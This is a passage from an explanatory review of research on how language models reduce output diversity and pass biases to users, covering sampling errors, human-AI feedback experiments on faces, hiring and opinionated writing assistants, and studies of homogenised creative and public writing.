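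### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

A model can give a varied list and still repeat itself whenever someone asks for a single answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

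They also asked GPT-4o to choose one option with a probability of 70% and another with 30%. It chose the first option in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

They measured such errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always choosing the first option gives an error of (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for a single draw, including step-by-step reasoning, had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. Two ways of asking for a description had errors of 0.03.

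Those tasks overstate the model's knowledge, because the prompt already contained the probabilities. A test using 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, because GPT-4o had to estimate the public's answers itself. When it answered as 100 personas, one at a time, the distribution of its answers had an error of 0.46 against the real results. Asking it once to describe the public's answers reduced the error to 0.22, about the same as verbalized sampling. The model evidently contained more information about the variety of opinion than its separate answers showed, though its description was still far from exact.

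Post-training seems to widen the gap. In OLMo 2, the average sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A Qwen base model trained further on code, without instructions, sampled no worse than the original. Its instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54, compared with 0.20 for the base model.

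The random numbers are also an example of models repeating themselves without agreeing much with each other. In five other model families, the most common numbers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

One solution is to have the model describe the options and let a random number generator choose between them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another method, which adds random strings to the prompt as a source of randomness. When a simulated survey needs a separate answer from every persona, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. This reduced the survey error by 21%.

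### Whether prompting can recover what training removed

The case against relying on prompts is that training has already changed the probabilities of a model's answers. *PRISM* (2026) notes that post-training data and learned weights, as well as sampling choices, can reduce variety, and cites Karouzos and colleagues' work on Olmo 3. If training has made an answer extremely unlikely after a particular prompt, repeated sampling with that prompt will almost never produce it.

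Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, provide evidence for this view. They told a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. Across their wider set of tests, the best method without training removed only 19% of the sampling error. One to three hours of training on a single processor brought the probability of heads down to 4%, still eight times the correct rate. Larger models without this training did no better than the small one.

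But the probability of an answer can change with the prompt. A model may be very unlikely to answer "thief" when simply asked for a metaphor for time, and quite likely to when asked for a comparison from an unexpected field. In the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, models compared time to 37 things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. The models could therefore produce more metaphors than their single-metaphor answers contained.

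The two sides have mostly measured different kinds of variety. Zhang and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues, measured how much a set of answers varies when the prompt asks for variety. Jang and colleagues, and Arabi and colleagues, measured whether repeated requests for one answer produce each option at the right frequency. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A list may be enough for someone who wants ten story ideas, but a researcher simulating a population needs the right frequencies, which training or an external random draw looks more likely to produce than rewording the request.

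Most people do not ask for variety, so prompting for it may have little effect unless providers build it into the product. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that providers could do this with a hidden instruction or by rewriting requests automatically. But if every provider encouraged the same alternatives, users could still end up with similar ideas.

The evidence that prompting increases diversity is weakest for differences between models. In the metaphor test, the most effective rewording increased effective rank by 26% between models, compared with 66% within them, and a second measure showed no gain between models. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious ideas, similarly reports that the prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but solutions from different models remained alike and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

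## Experiments in which people take on a system's bias

A model can pass its bias on to later training data only if it changes what people write or decide. People may follow a system's advice while it is on the screen, which is enough to spread its bias through work done with the system. They may also keep making the system's errors when they work without it, which *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* calls an inherited bias.

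### Sad faces

The laboratory experiment closest to the full cycle comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants looked at 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each. They answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.
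2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300. After each answer they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of 50 sets and 61.4% in the last.

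The figures in the third step include only answers that participants gave before seeing the classifier's answer to the same set. Copying therefore cannot explain the rise, and the participants must have learned to lean towards "sad".

The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training labels, which were the first group's answers, were correct only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot used correct labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", the classifier also answered "more sad" 53% of the time. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Random labels have nothing to do with the faces, so the more common label is always the better guess.

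A language model that samples its answers does not necessarily exaggerate a split in this way, so the second step is weaker evidence about chatbots than the third.

Even in the last block, the people in the third step leaned less towards "sad" than the classifier did, so they did not exaggerate the bias further. The classifier had preserved and enlarged a bias that people working alone tended to lose with practice. The first group's share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones.

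Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but this experiment ran the cycle only once. To observe this effect, they would have had to train a second classifier on the third group's answers and check whether it was more biased than the first.

### Does it matter who the partner is?

Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the classifier. Fifty participants saw 100 of the first group's answers and then judged ten new sets each. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then saw these participants' answers, as the earlier group had seen the classifier's, and did not become significantly more biased.

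The researchers misled two further groups of 50 participants about their partner. The last column of the table gives the rise in "more sad" answers over the participants' baseline, in percentage points.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| Classifier | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
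| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 |

People were far more willing to change an answer when they believed their partner was an AI. This belief had a less clear effect on the bias they learned, and the effect emerged only over time. Whether the answers actually came from an AI or from people had a clearer effect on what they learned, probably because the classifier's answers were more biased towards "sad" and more consistent than those from a mixture of people.

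The classifier was about three times as biased towards "sad" as the human partners were, and participants who thought it was a person still picked up some of its bias. A person with an equally strong and consistent bias might well have had a similar effect, so the comparison does not show that only machines spread bias.

### Moving dots and pictures of managers

The second experiment tested whether a system can bias people who start without a bias, and whether an accurate system helps them. In each trial, participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and then estimated what percentage were moving to the right. The 120 participants did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one gave estimates that averaged 25 percentage points too high, and one made large random errors in both directions.

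People seem to learn from a system's answers whether those answers are right or wrong. With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were about 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only that algorithm for five blocks. Their bias rose by an average of 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, and kept growing over the blocks. With the accurate algorithm, the average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and a longer follow-up produced a larger improvement.

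Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers found that the effects were equally large after scaling each change to make the two comparable.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the people in its pictures were white men. In each of 100 trials, 50 participants saw three of these pictures together for 1.5 seconds. Before and after these trials, they repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Among another 50 people, who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

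The pictures shifted people's choices towards white men, but it is less clear whether this made those choices less accurate. Men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States, so the share held by white men could be between 32% and 38%. The experiment also did not compare the pictures with equally skewed photographs of real people. Guilbeault and colleagues' image-search experiment suggests that ordinary online pictures can influence beliefs about jobs too.

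These three experiments used a classifier, fixed formulas and an image generator, but no language model. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* is closer to chatbot use because its third experiment had GPT-3.5 write character descriptions. These reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. Participants chose personality traits for men and women, first alone and then with the descriptions. Reinforcing descriptions made their choices more stereotyped, while challenging ones reversed the stereotypes. The effects matched those of earlier experiments in which a recommender gave no explanation. The researchers decided which way the descriptions leaned, so the results are evidence of how people respond to slanted text, not of GPT-3.5's own bias.

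### Choosing candidates with a biased recommender

Human review protects against biased hiring software only if reviewers correct the software's bias. Employers often present such review as a safeguard. In one survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that use hiring software said they do not reject applicants without human review.

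*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take on a system's bias, using 528 American participants. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers had matched these four résumés for quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

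Participants did this four times, first without recommendations and then with balanced, moderately biased and extremely biased recommendations in random order. The recommendations were simulated, but the moderate rates of bias came from a test in which three language models ranked the same kinds of résumé. Some participants saw a moderate bias in the opposite direction. The analysis covers 1,526 choices in 16 occupations.

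The table compares how often the recommendations favoured white candidates with how often participants chose two white men.

| Recommendations | System, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | System, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
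| Moderately against | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always for | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always against | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's rates when its bias was moderate, but they did when the bias was extreme, although people still followed the system most of the time. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concluded that people accept an AI's biases unless those biases are obvious. Marin-Llobet and colleagues likewise write that participants pushed back only against extreme bias.

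The figures may have a simpler explanation. Suppose people follow 90% of all recommendations and do the opposite in the other 10%. They would then choose white candidates 90% of the time when the system always favours them, and 69% of the time when it favours them 74% of the time, which is not far from the 75% observed. Any departure from the extreme system's advice lowers the rate, whereas departures from the moderate system's advice partly cancel out. Participants may therefore have been about as willing to follow the extreme system as the moderate one.

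Participants also had little chance to recognise a bias, because each saw each level only once. A recruiter who reviewed hundreds of applications with the same system could notice a pattern, or might come to trust the system.

Participants also lost nothing by following the advice, since the qualified candidates were equally good. Time was short, and the recommendation was an easy way to break a tie. People might rely on it less if it favoured a visibly weaker candidate. Some participants were probably not reading closely, since the researchers discarded 15% of the original choices for including the unqualified candidate. Few real recruiters would be so careless, though many have no more time per résumé.

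The system could push people against common stereotypes as easily as towards them. A feedback loop in which people adopt the model's bias could therefore reduce an existing inequality, depending on the direction of that bias. Wilson and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Opinions are a harder test than faces or equally good résumés, because people often have reasons for them. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of the people with an assistant, hidden instructions made it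 argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

The assistant affected both people's posts and the opinions they reported afterwards. People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in any given sentence as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. On average, opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

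Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. The assistant had a larger effect on the fastest writers, whose posts shifted by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing still shifted by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task. Two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, address this gap and several others. Dolan (2026) covers them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

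In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some read a list of the same arguments before they wrote, and some had no help. The suggestions shifted opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

Opinions also moved among the about 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. These people were not a random group, but that probably makes the result stronger. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so one would expect those who accepted none to be further from its view.

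The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, with suggestions from GPT-4, about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side compared with each person's earlier answers, while the control group's opinions did not move.

This is good evidence that a slanted assistant can change opinions in the short term, even on contentious subjects. The replication is not fully independent, since four of the five researchers behind the 2023 experiment also worked on the new ones.

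The cause is still uncertain. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. The first two explanations fit less well with the people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also influenced what they wrote.

### Whether warnings help

People rarely notice the influence. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who had used an opinionated assistant said they felt in control of their writing. Because they could accept or reject every sentence, they may have overlooked the assistant's influence on which ideas they considered.

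In the second of the new experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion.

The hiring experiment is slightly more encouraging. Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to see whether they associate white people with high status. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The test may also have revealed what the researchers were studying, which they had otherwise tried to hide.

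Recognising a bias in a particular recommendation may work better than a general warning. Wilson and colleagues cite Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), who found that people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias. In Wilson and colleagues' own data, participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when an extremely biased system followed the usual stereotypes, but their choices shifted by 49 percentage points when it reversed them. These participants may have been alert only to the kind of bias they expected. This analysis was exploratory, and people who notice a bias may be those who rely less on advice anyway.

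Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may need to appear alongside each biased suggestion. That would require software that can detect the slant, and a provider with such software could also correct the suggestion. The accurate algorithm in the dot experiment improved people's judgement, so reducing the system's errors looks more promising than asking users to resist them.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

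Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback between models and users could lock in false beliefs. They object that much of the existing evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. They also note that most studies test only AI's influence on people, although a feedback loop also requires people to influence AI.

The first objection applies strongly to the face and dot experiments. Participants had no prior stake in the answers, saw the system's response in every trial and had little else to rely on. Opinions still shifted in the writing experiments, which are more realistic because people could ignore the suggestions and many already had firm views on some of the topics.

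However, those assistants were unusually one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong slant to test how much influence was possible, and 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary chatbot may lean less, or lean in different directions on different topics. Its users also choose when to ask for help and can consult other sources. A typical assistant may therefore shift opinions by well under half a point.

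Because the experiments were short, they could understate or overstate the effect of long-term use. Bias grew with repeated trials in both the face and the dot experiments, so months of use might have a larger effect than a single session. The bias might also fade as soon as people talk to someone else. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long it lasts, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term changes in opinion. An effect that faded overnight could still matter for someone who uses the same assistant every day.

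It is also uncertain whether such influence makes people more alike. If everyone's opinion moves half a point in the same direction, the average changes but the differences between people do not. Opinions converge only if people who start further from the model's view move further towards it, as they do in Thejaswi and colleagues' equations. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, which gives some reason to doubt that people move in this way.

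## Stories and essays written with a shared assistant

To find out whether an assistant makes its users more alike, researchers have to compare the texts of different people with one another.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open sea, in a jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence story ideas, one in one group and up to five in the other, and nearly nine in ten did so. They could not copy and paste the ideas.

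Another 600 people then rated about six stories each on nine-point scales, before learning which writers had used AI. The novelty score covered how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its readers and could become a book that a publisher would take on.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
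| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

These gains are modest. When writers could get up to five ideas from AI, their stories' average novelty score rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 and usefulness from about 5.0 to 5.5. Readers also found the stories more enjoyable and better written, but no funnier. Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than the other writers rated theirs.

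Most of the benefit went to the less creative writers. Before writing, everyone took the divergent association test, one of the three that Wenger and Kenett used. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7%, their usefulness by 11.5%, and ratings of how well written they were by up to 26.6%. High scorers gained almost nothing, so the ideas brought weaker writers up to the level of stronger ones.

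### What a tenth of the range means

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by converting each story into an embedding, taking its cosine similarity to the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, and multiplying the result by 100. Because the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.10 points, the researchers also express the 0.87-point rise as 10.7% of that range. For writers with up to five ideas, the rise is 8.9% of the range.

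The 10.7% is a share of the band's width, not the share of words or plots the stories had in common or the share of variety that disappeared. If the adults in a room differ in height by up to 50 centimetres and all put on five-centimetre heels, their average height rises by 10% of the range, but nobody is 10% taller. The band's width depends on the two most extreme stories, so a larger sample would probably have a wider band, and the same rise would be a smaller percentage of it.

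Scores against an average are also higher than scores between pairs of texts, because averaging cancels out much of what is distinctive in each text. If every pair in a large group had a similarity of 0.64, each text would score about 0.80 against the average of the rest. The scores are therefore not comparable with the pairwise figures in *Artificial Hivemind*.

The stories probably converged because writers started from the idea they received. Stories by people with access to AI were about 5% closer in meaning to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories. The experiment may exaggerate this effect, because the software sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer on a topic. People who write their own requests would probably get more varied ideas.

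### A gain for each writer, a loss for the group

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. Suppose each of 100 writers gains 5 points from using AI, but each user lowers every writer's score by 0.1 points by making the market less varied. Anyone who starts using AI gains a net 4.9 points, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, each loses 10 points in exchange for the 5 gained, and ends up 5 points worse off than if nobody had used it.

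With a penalty of 0.02 points, everyone would still end up 3 points ahead and there would be no dilemma. The experiment measured each writer's gain and found that the stories were less varied, but it did not measure how much this matters to readers. Each evaluator read only about six stories, drawn at random from all three groups, so they had little chance to tire of a familiar plot. If most published stories came from the same assistant, readers might rate them as less novel.

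Writers would also need a reason to keep using the assistant. They couldn't detect the improvement in their own work, and those who thought poorly of their stories had not used AI more than the others. The spiral that Doshi and Hauser describe, in which success encourages more use, therefore depends on editors or readers rewarding the assisted stories.

### Indian writers and American style

Writers can converge on a style that some of them already use. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or to receive suggestions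 of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused.

The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less.

To find out which group's writing had moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues also compared groups in which only one side had suggestions. The two groups' writing was 0.22 standard deviations more similar when only the Indians had suggestions than when neither group did, and 0.12 more similar when only the Americans had them. This points to a stronger pull towards American style, but the difference is small. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are.

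A second test supports the finding that the groups converged. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a text's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted writers. Writers did not need to mention foods or festivals in the emails, so the suggestions must have changed something subtler. Corrected grammar does not seem to be the main reason for the convergence, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

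There is weaker evidence that suggestions changed what people wrote about. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, but most Indian participants kept typing instead of accepting it. Three of their assisted essays were about sushi, compared with none of the unaided ones. The share about Christmas hardly changed (13.9% against 12.5%).

When Indians wrote about their own traditions, the assistant's suggestions made some descriptions more generic. Unaided essays on Diwali often described religious rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Assisted essays tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are part of Diwali but also of many other festivals.

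Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Americans benefited more from the assistant, but the inequality appears only in speed per accepted suggestion, which was lower for Indians. Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. Speed per accepted suggestion is a writer's words per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people write equally fast, and one accepts four suggestions and the other five, the second person scores 20% lower even if every suggestion was equally helpful.

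Indians accepted more suggestions, and about 53% of their text came from the assistant, compared with 42% for Americans. They also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts. They may have needed more suggestions because each one fitted less well, as the researchers propose, or they may have liked using them. They saved about as much time as the Americans but lost more of their own style.

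Such changes may not add up to a lasting loss of culture. A Chinese news report on AI and cultural sameness, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi's view that new cultures have kept emerging on a small scale during globalisation, even as the number of languages has fallen.

### Nineteen studies together

Both experiments tested one assistant on a few short tasks. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies comparing people who worked with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an overall increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from people using AI will be higher than one from people working without it about 59% of the time, compared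 with 50% if AI had no effect.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The researchers found no strong evidence of differences between the other three kinds of task, which were writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. An assistant may therefore reduce variety more in a company's brainstorming than in fiction.

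Striking results are easier to publish, which can make an average effect look too large. De Rooij and Biskjaer checked for this publication bias and concluded that it does not explain their result, but such checks can miss a moderate bias when there are only 19 studies. The combined effect is good evidence that sharing an assistant usually makes people's work somewhat more alike, but its exact size is less certain. Most of the studies used text, so the result may not apply to other media such as music.

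In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors have since described the same combination of better individual work and less collective variety in other settings, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

### A month after using ChatGPT

If people merely copy an assistant's ideas, the similarity between their ideas should disappear when they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* with 61 university students over seven days. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an object and proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 on the five days between. About a month later, the researchers invited all of the students to list uses for a sponge without ChatGPT.

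The table gives the average similarity between different people's lists of uses.

| Day | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2–6 (range) | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.09–0.16 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The students wrote lists that scored higher for novelty and usefulness while they had ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues report that this advantage had disappeared by day 7, but the extra similarity remained on day 30. However, one of their tables shows the former ChatGPT users slightly ahead on novelty that day.

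A lasting effect is plausible, because people could remember the kinds of answer ChatGPT gave and reuse them. But the pattern over time is odd, because the difference was larger a month after the students stopped using ChatGPT than it was the day after, and a separate measure, the area the lists covered on a two-dimensional plot, showed no difference on day 7. The object changed each day, which may explain some of this. Perhaps a few students also used a chatbot for the follow-up survey, although widespread use is unlikely because their creativity scores were ordinary.

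Each group had about 30 people, so a few unusual lists could also change the averages. This experiment is not the only evidence, because De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence across the few studies in their analysis that retested people later, though they treat the finding as preliminary. Larger groups and several follow-up tests would be needed to show how quickly the effect fades.

### More variety within a person's work, less between people

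Not every study finds a loss. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* describes an experiment in which 225 university students did a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it wrote better but had a worse experience of writing. According to a summary by IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, research by Mei and others (2025) found that AI could contribute to collective creativity without reducing intellectual diversity.

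Some studies appear to disagree because they measure different things. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT made each person's list of uses more varied, but the lists overlapped more with each other. On the fourth day, for example, ChatGPT users named an average of 9.8 categories of use, while the others named 6.1. To see how both can happen, suppose three people each think of two uses that nobody else has, giving the group six. If an assistant instead gives all three the same four uses, each person has twice as many but the group has only four.

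Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions raised the proportion of different words in Indians' texts to the American level, even as their style became less distinct. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models generally make wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. A study that counts different words may therefore find more diversity even when the ideas have become more similar.

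The age of the models is another reason for caution. Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4, as did Liu and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o. Both models are several generations old. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models in 2026 and found that answers from the same model were still about as similar to each other as in earlier models. Newer assistants therefore probably also make different people's writing more similar, but the test did not include human writers.

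### Designing assistants that keep writers apart

Doshi and Hauser's results suggest that offering writers more ideas, the simplest remedy, does little by itself. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas produced stories almost as similar as those by writers who could ask for only one. The writers allowed five requested about two and a half on average, and GPT-4 was not instructed to make the ideas different.

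Jain and colleagues wrote task-specific prompts that give such an instruction. They argue that variety need not reduce quality if the measure of quality also fits the task.

Their tests compare answers from the same model, however, and a varied list does not guarantee variety between users. Variety across the group depends on different people seeing different suggestions. Suppose an assistant shows everyone the same five plots. If people choose at random, two writers will pick the same plot 20% of the time. If 60% prefer one plot and 10% choose each of the others, the figure rises to 40%. An assistant that gave each writer one plot at random from a list of 50 would reduce it to 2%.

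One way to do this is to tell the assistant about the writer. 刘's report includes advice to add one's social and cultural background, or examples of one's own style, to the prompt. Sourati and colleagues warn that models given a group identity may reproduce only the average view of that group, or an outsider's stereotype of it. An assistant that knows its user is Indian might suggest Diwali instead of Christmas but describe it the same way to everyone. Samples of a person's writing seem more promising because they differ between members of the same group.

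Sourati and colleagues also discuss systems in which several artificial personas contribute contrasting views. These systems can widen the range of ideas and vocabulary, but it is unclear whether that range matches the views of real people. If every user consulted the same panel of personas, the panel could itself make their ideas and vocabulary more alike.

Another option is to bring in the assistant later, when writers already have a plot and so cannot start from GPT-4's. Doshi and Hauser propose testing whether writers would choose to use AI to improve an existing draft. Agarwal and colleagues' records give some support for waiting. When Indian participants began to write about a public figure, the assistant's first suggestion was never the person they finally chose and was almost always Western. The assistant suggested the intended name only after participants had typed more of that name.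 In preliminary tests, GPT-4o also adapted its suggestions when the preceding text gave an Indian context.

An assistant that waits for a complete draft might not protect a writer's style as well as it protects their choice of subject. Participants accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a text and 15.9% in the last third. The assistant could still replace much of the draft's wording, so a test of this design would need to compare the finished texts for both ideas and style.

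## Public writing and speech since the release of ChatGPT

In the writing experiments, researchers knew who had used an assistant. Nobody keeps such a record for published text, so studies of public language compare writing from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with writing from afterwards. If the later texts look more like a model's output, there are three possible explanations:

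- a model wrote them;
- a person wrote them and used a model to edit them;
- a person wrote them alone, after absorbing a model's habits.

Users themselves change only if they pick up language habits from a model's output. Text that a model writes or edits can still make public writing more uniform, and later models may train on that text, but the people involved may write much as before without the tool.

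### Stories, local news and abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether public writing has become less varied. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and combines three studies, which use seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. Zhivar Sourati also led the opinion article on homogenisation.

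The first study followed 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites. All three series start in January 2018. The news articles end in November 2023 and the other two series in November 2024. The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the share of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how much the scores varied between texts each month. For example, if three stories score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in one month and three others score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in a later month, the average is the same but the variance has fallen by 75%.

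The study used an interrupted time series to look for an effect of ChatGPT. This method fits a line to the monthly variance before the launch, then estimates whether the level jumped at the launch and whether the slope changed afterwards.

| Source | Variance before the launch | At the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Falling |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling, but only just significant |
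| Computer science abstracts | Already falling | No clear change | Falling nearly three times as fast |

Writing became less varied in all three sources after ChatGPT's launch. Sourati and colleagues also describe an immediate drop in variety, and Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) repeats this claim, but only the local news shows such a drop. Even that drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few local reporters can have adopted it within weeks. A change in the news site's contributors or templates could have had the same effect.

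The method has no comparison group of writers without access to ChatGPT, so other changes at the time could have contributed to the decline. Sourati and colleagues therefore tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months improved predictions of the variance made from its past values. It did for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news.

This link is weaker than it sounds. The test on Reddit stories used values from the previous 20 months, so it had to estimate 41 coefficients from about 60 months of data. The AI shares came from Binoculars, a program that flags unusually predictable text. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, ran Binoculars on abstracts from the same website. Its average score did not change between 2018 and 2025 and hardly changed after GPT-4o mini revised the abstracts. The program may therefore miss much of the AI use in this kind of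 text.

### What happens when a model rewrites a text

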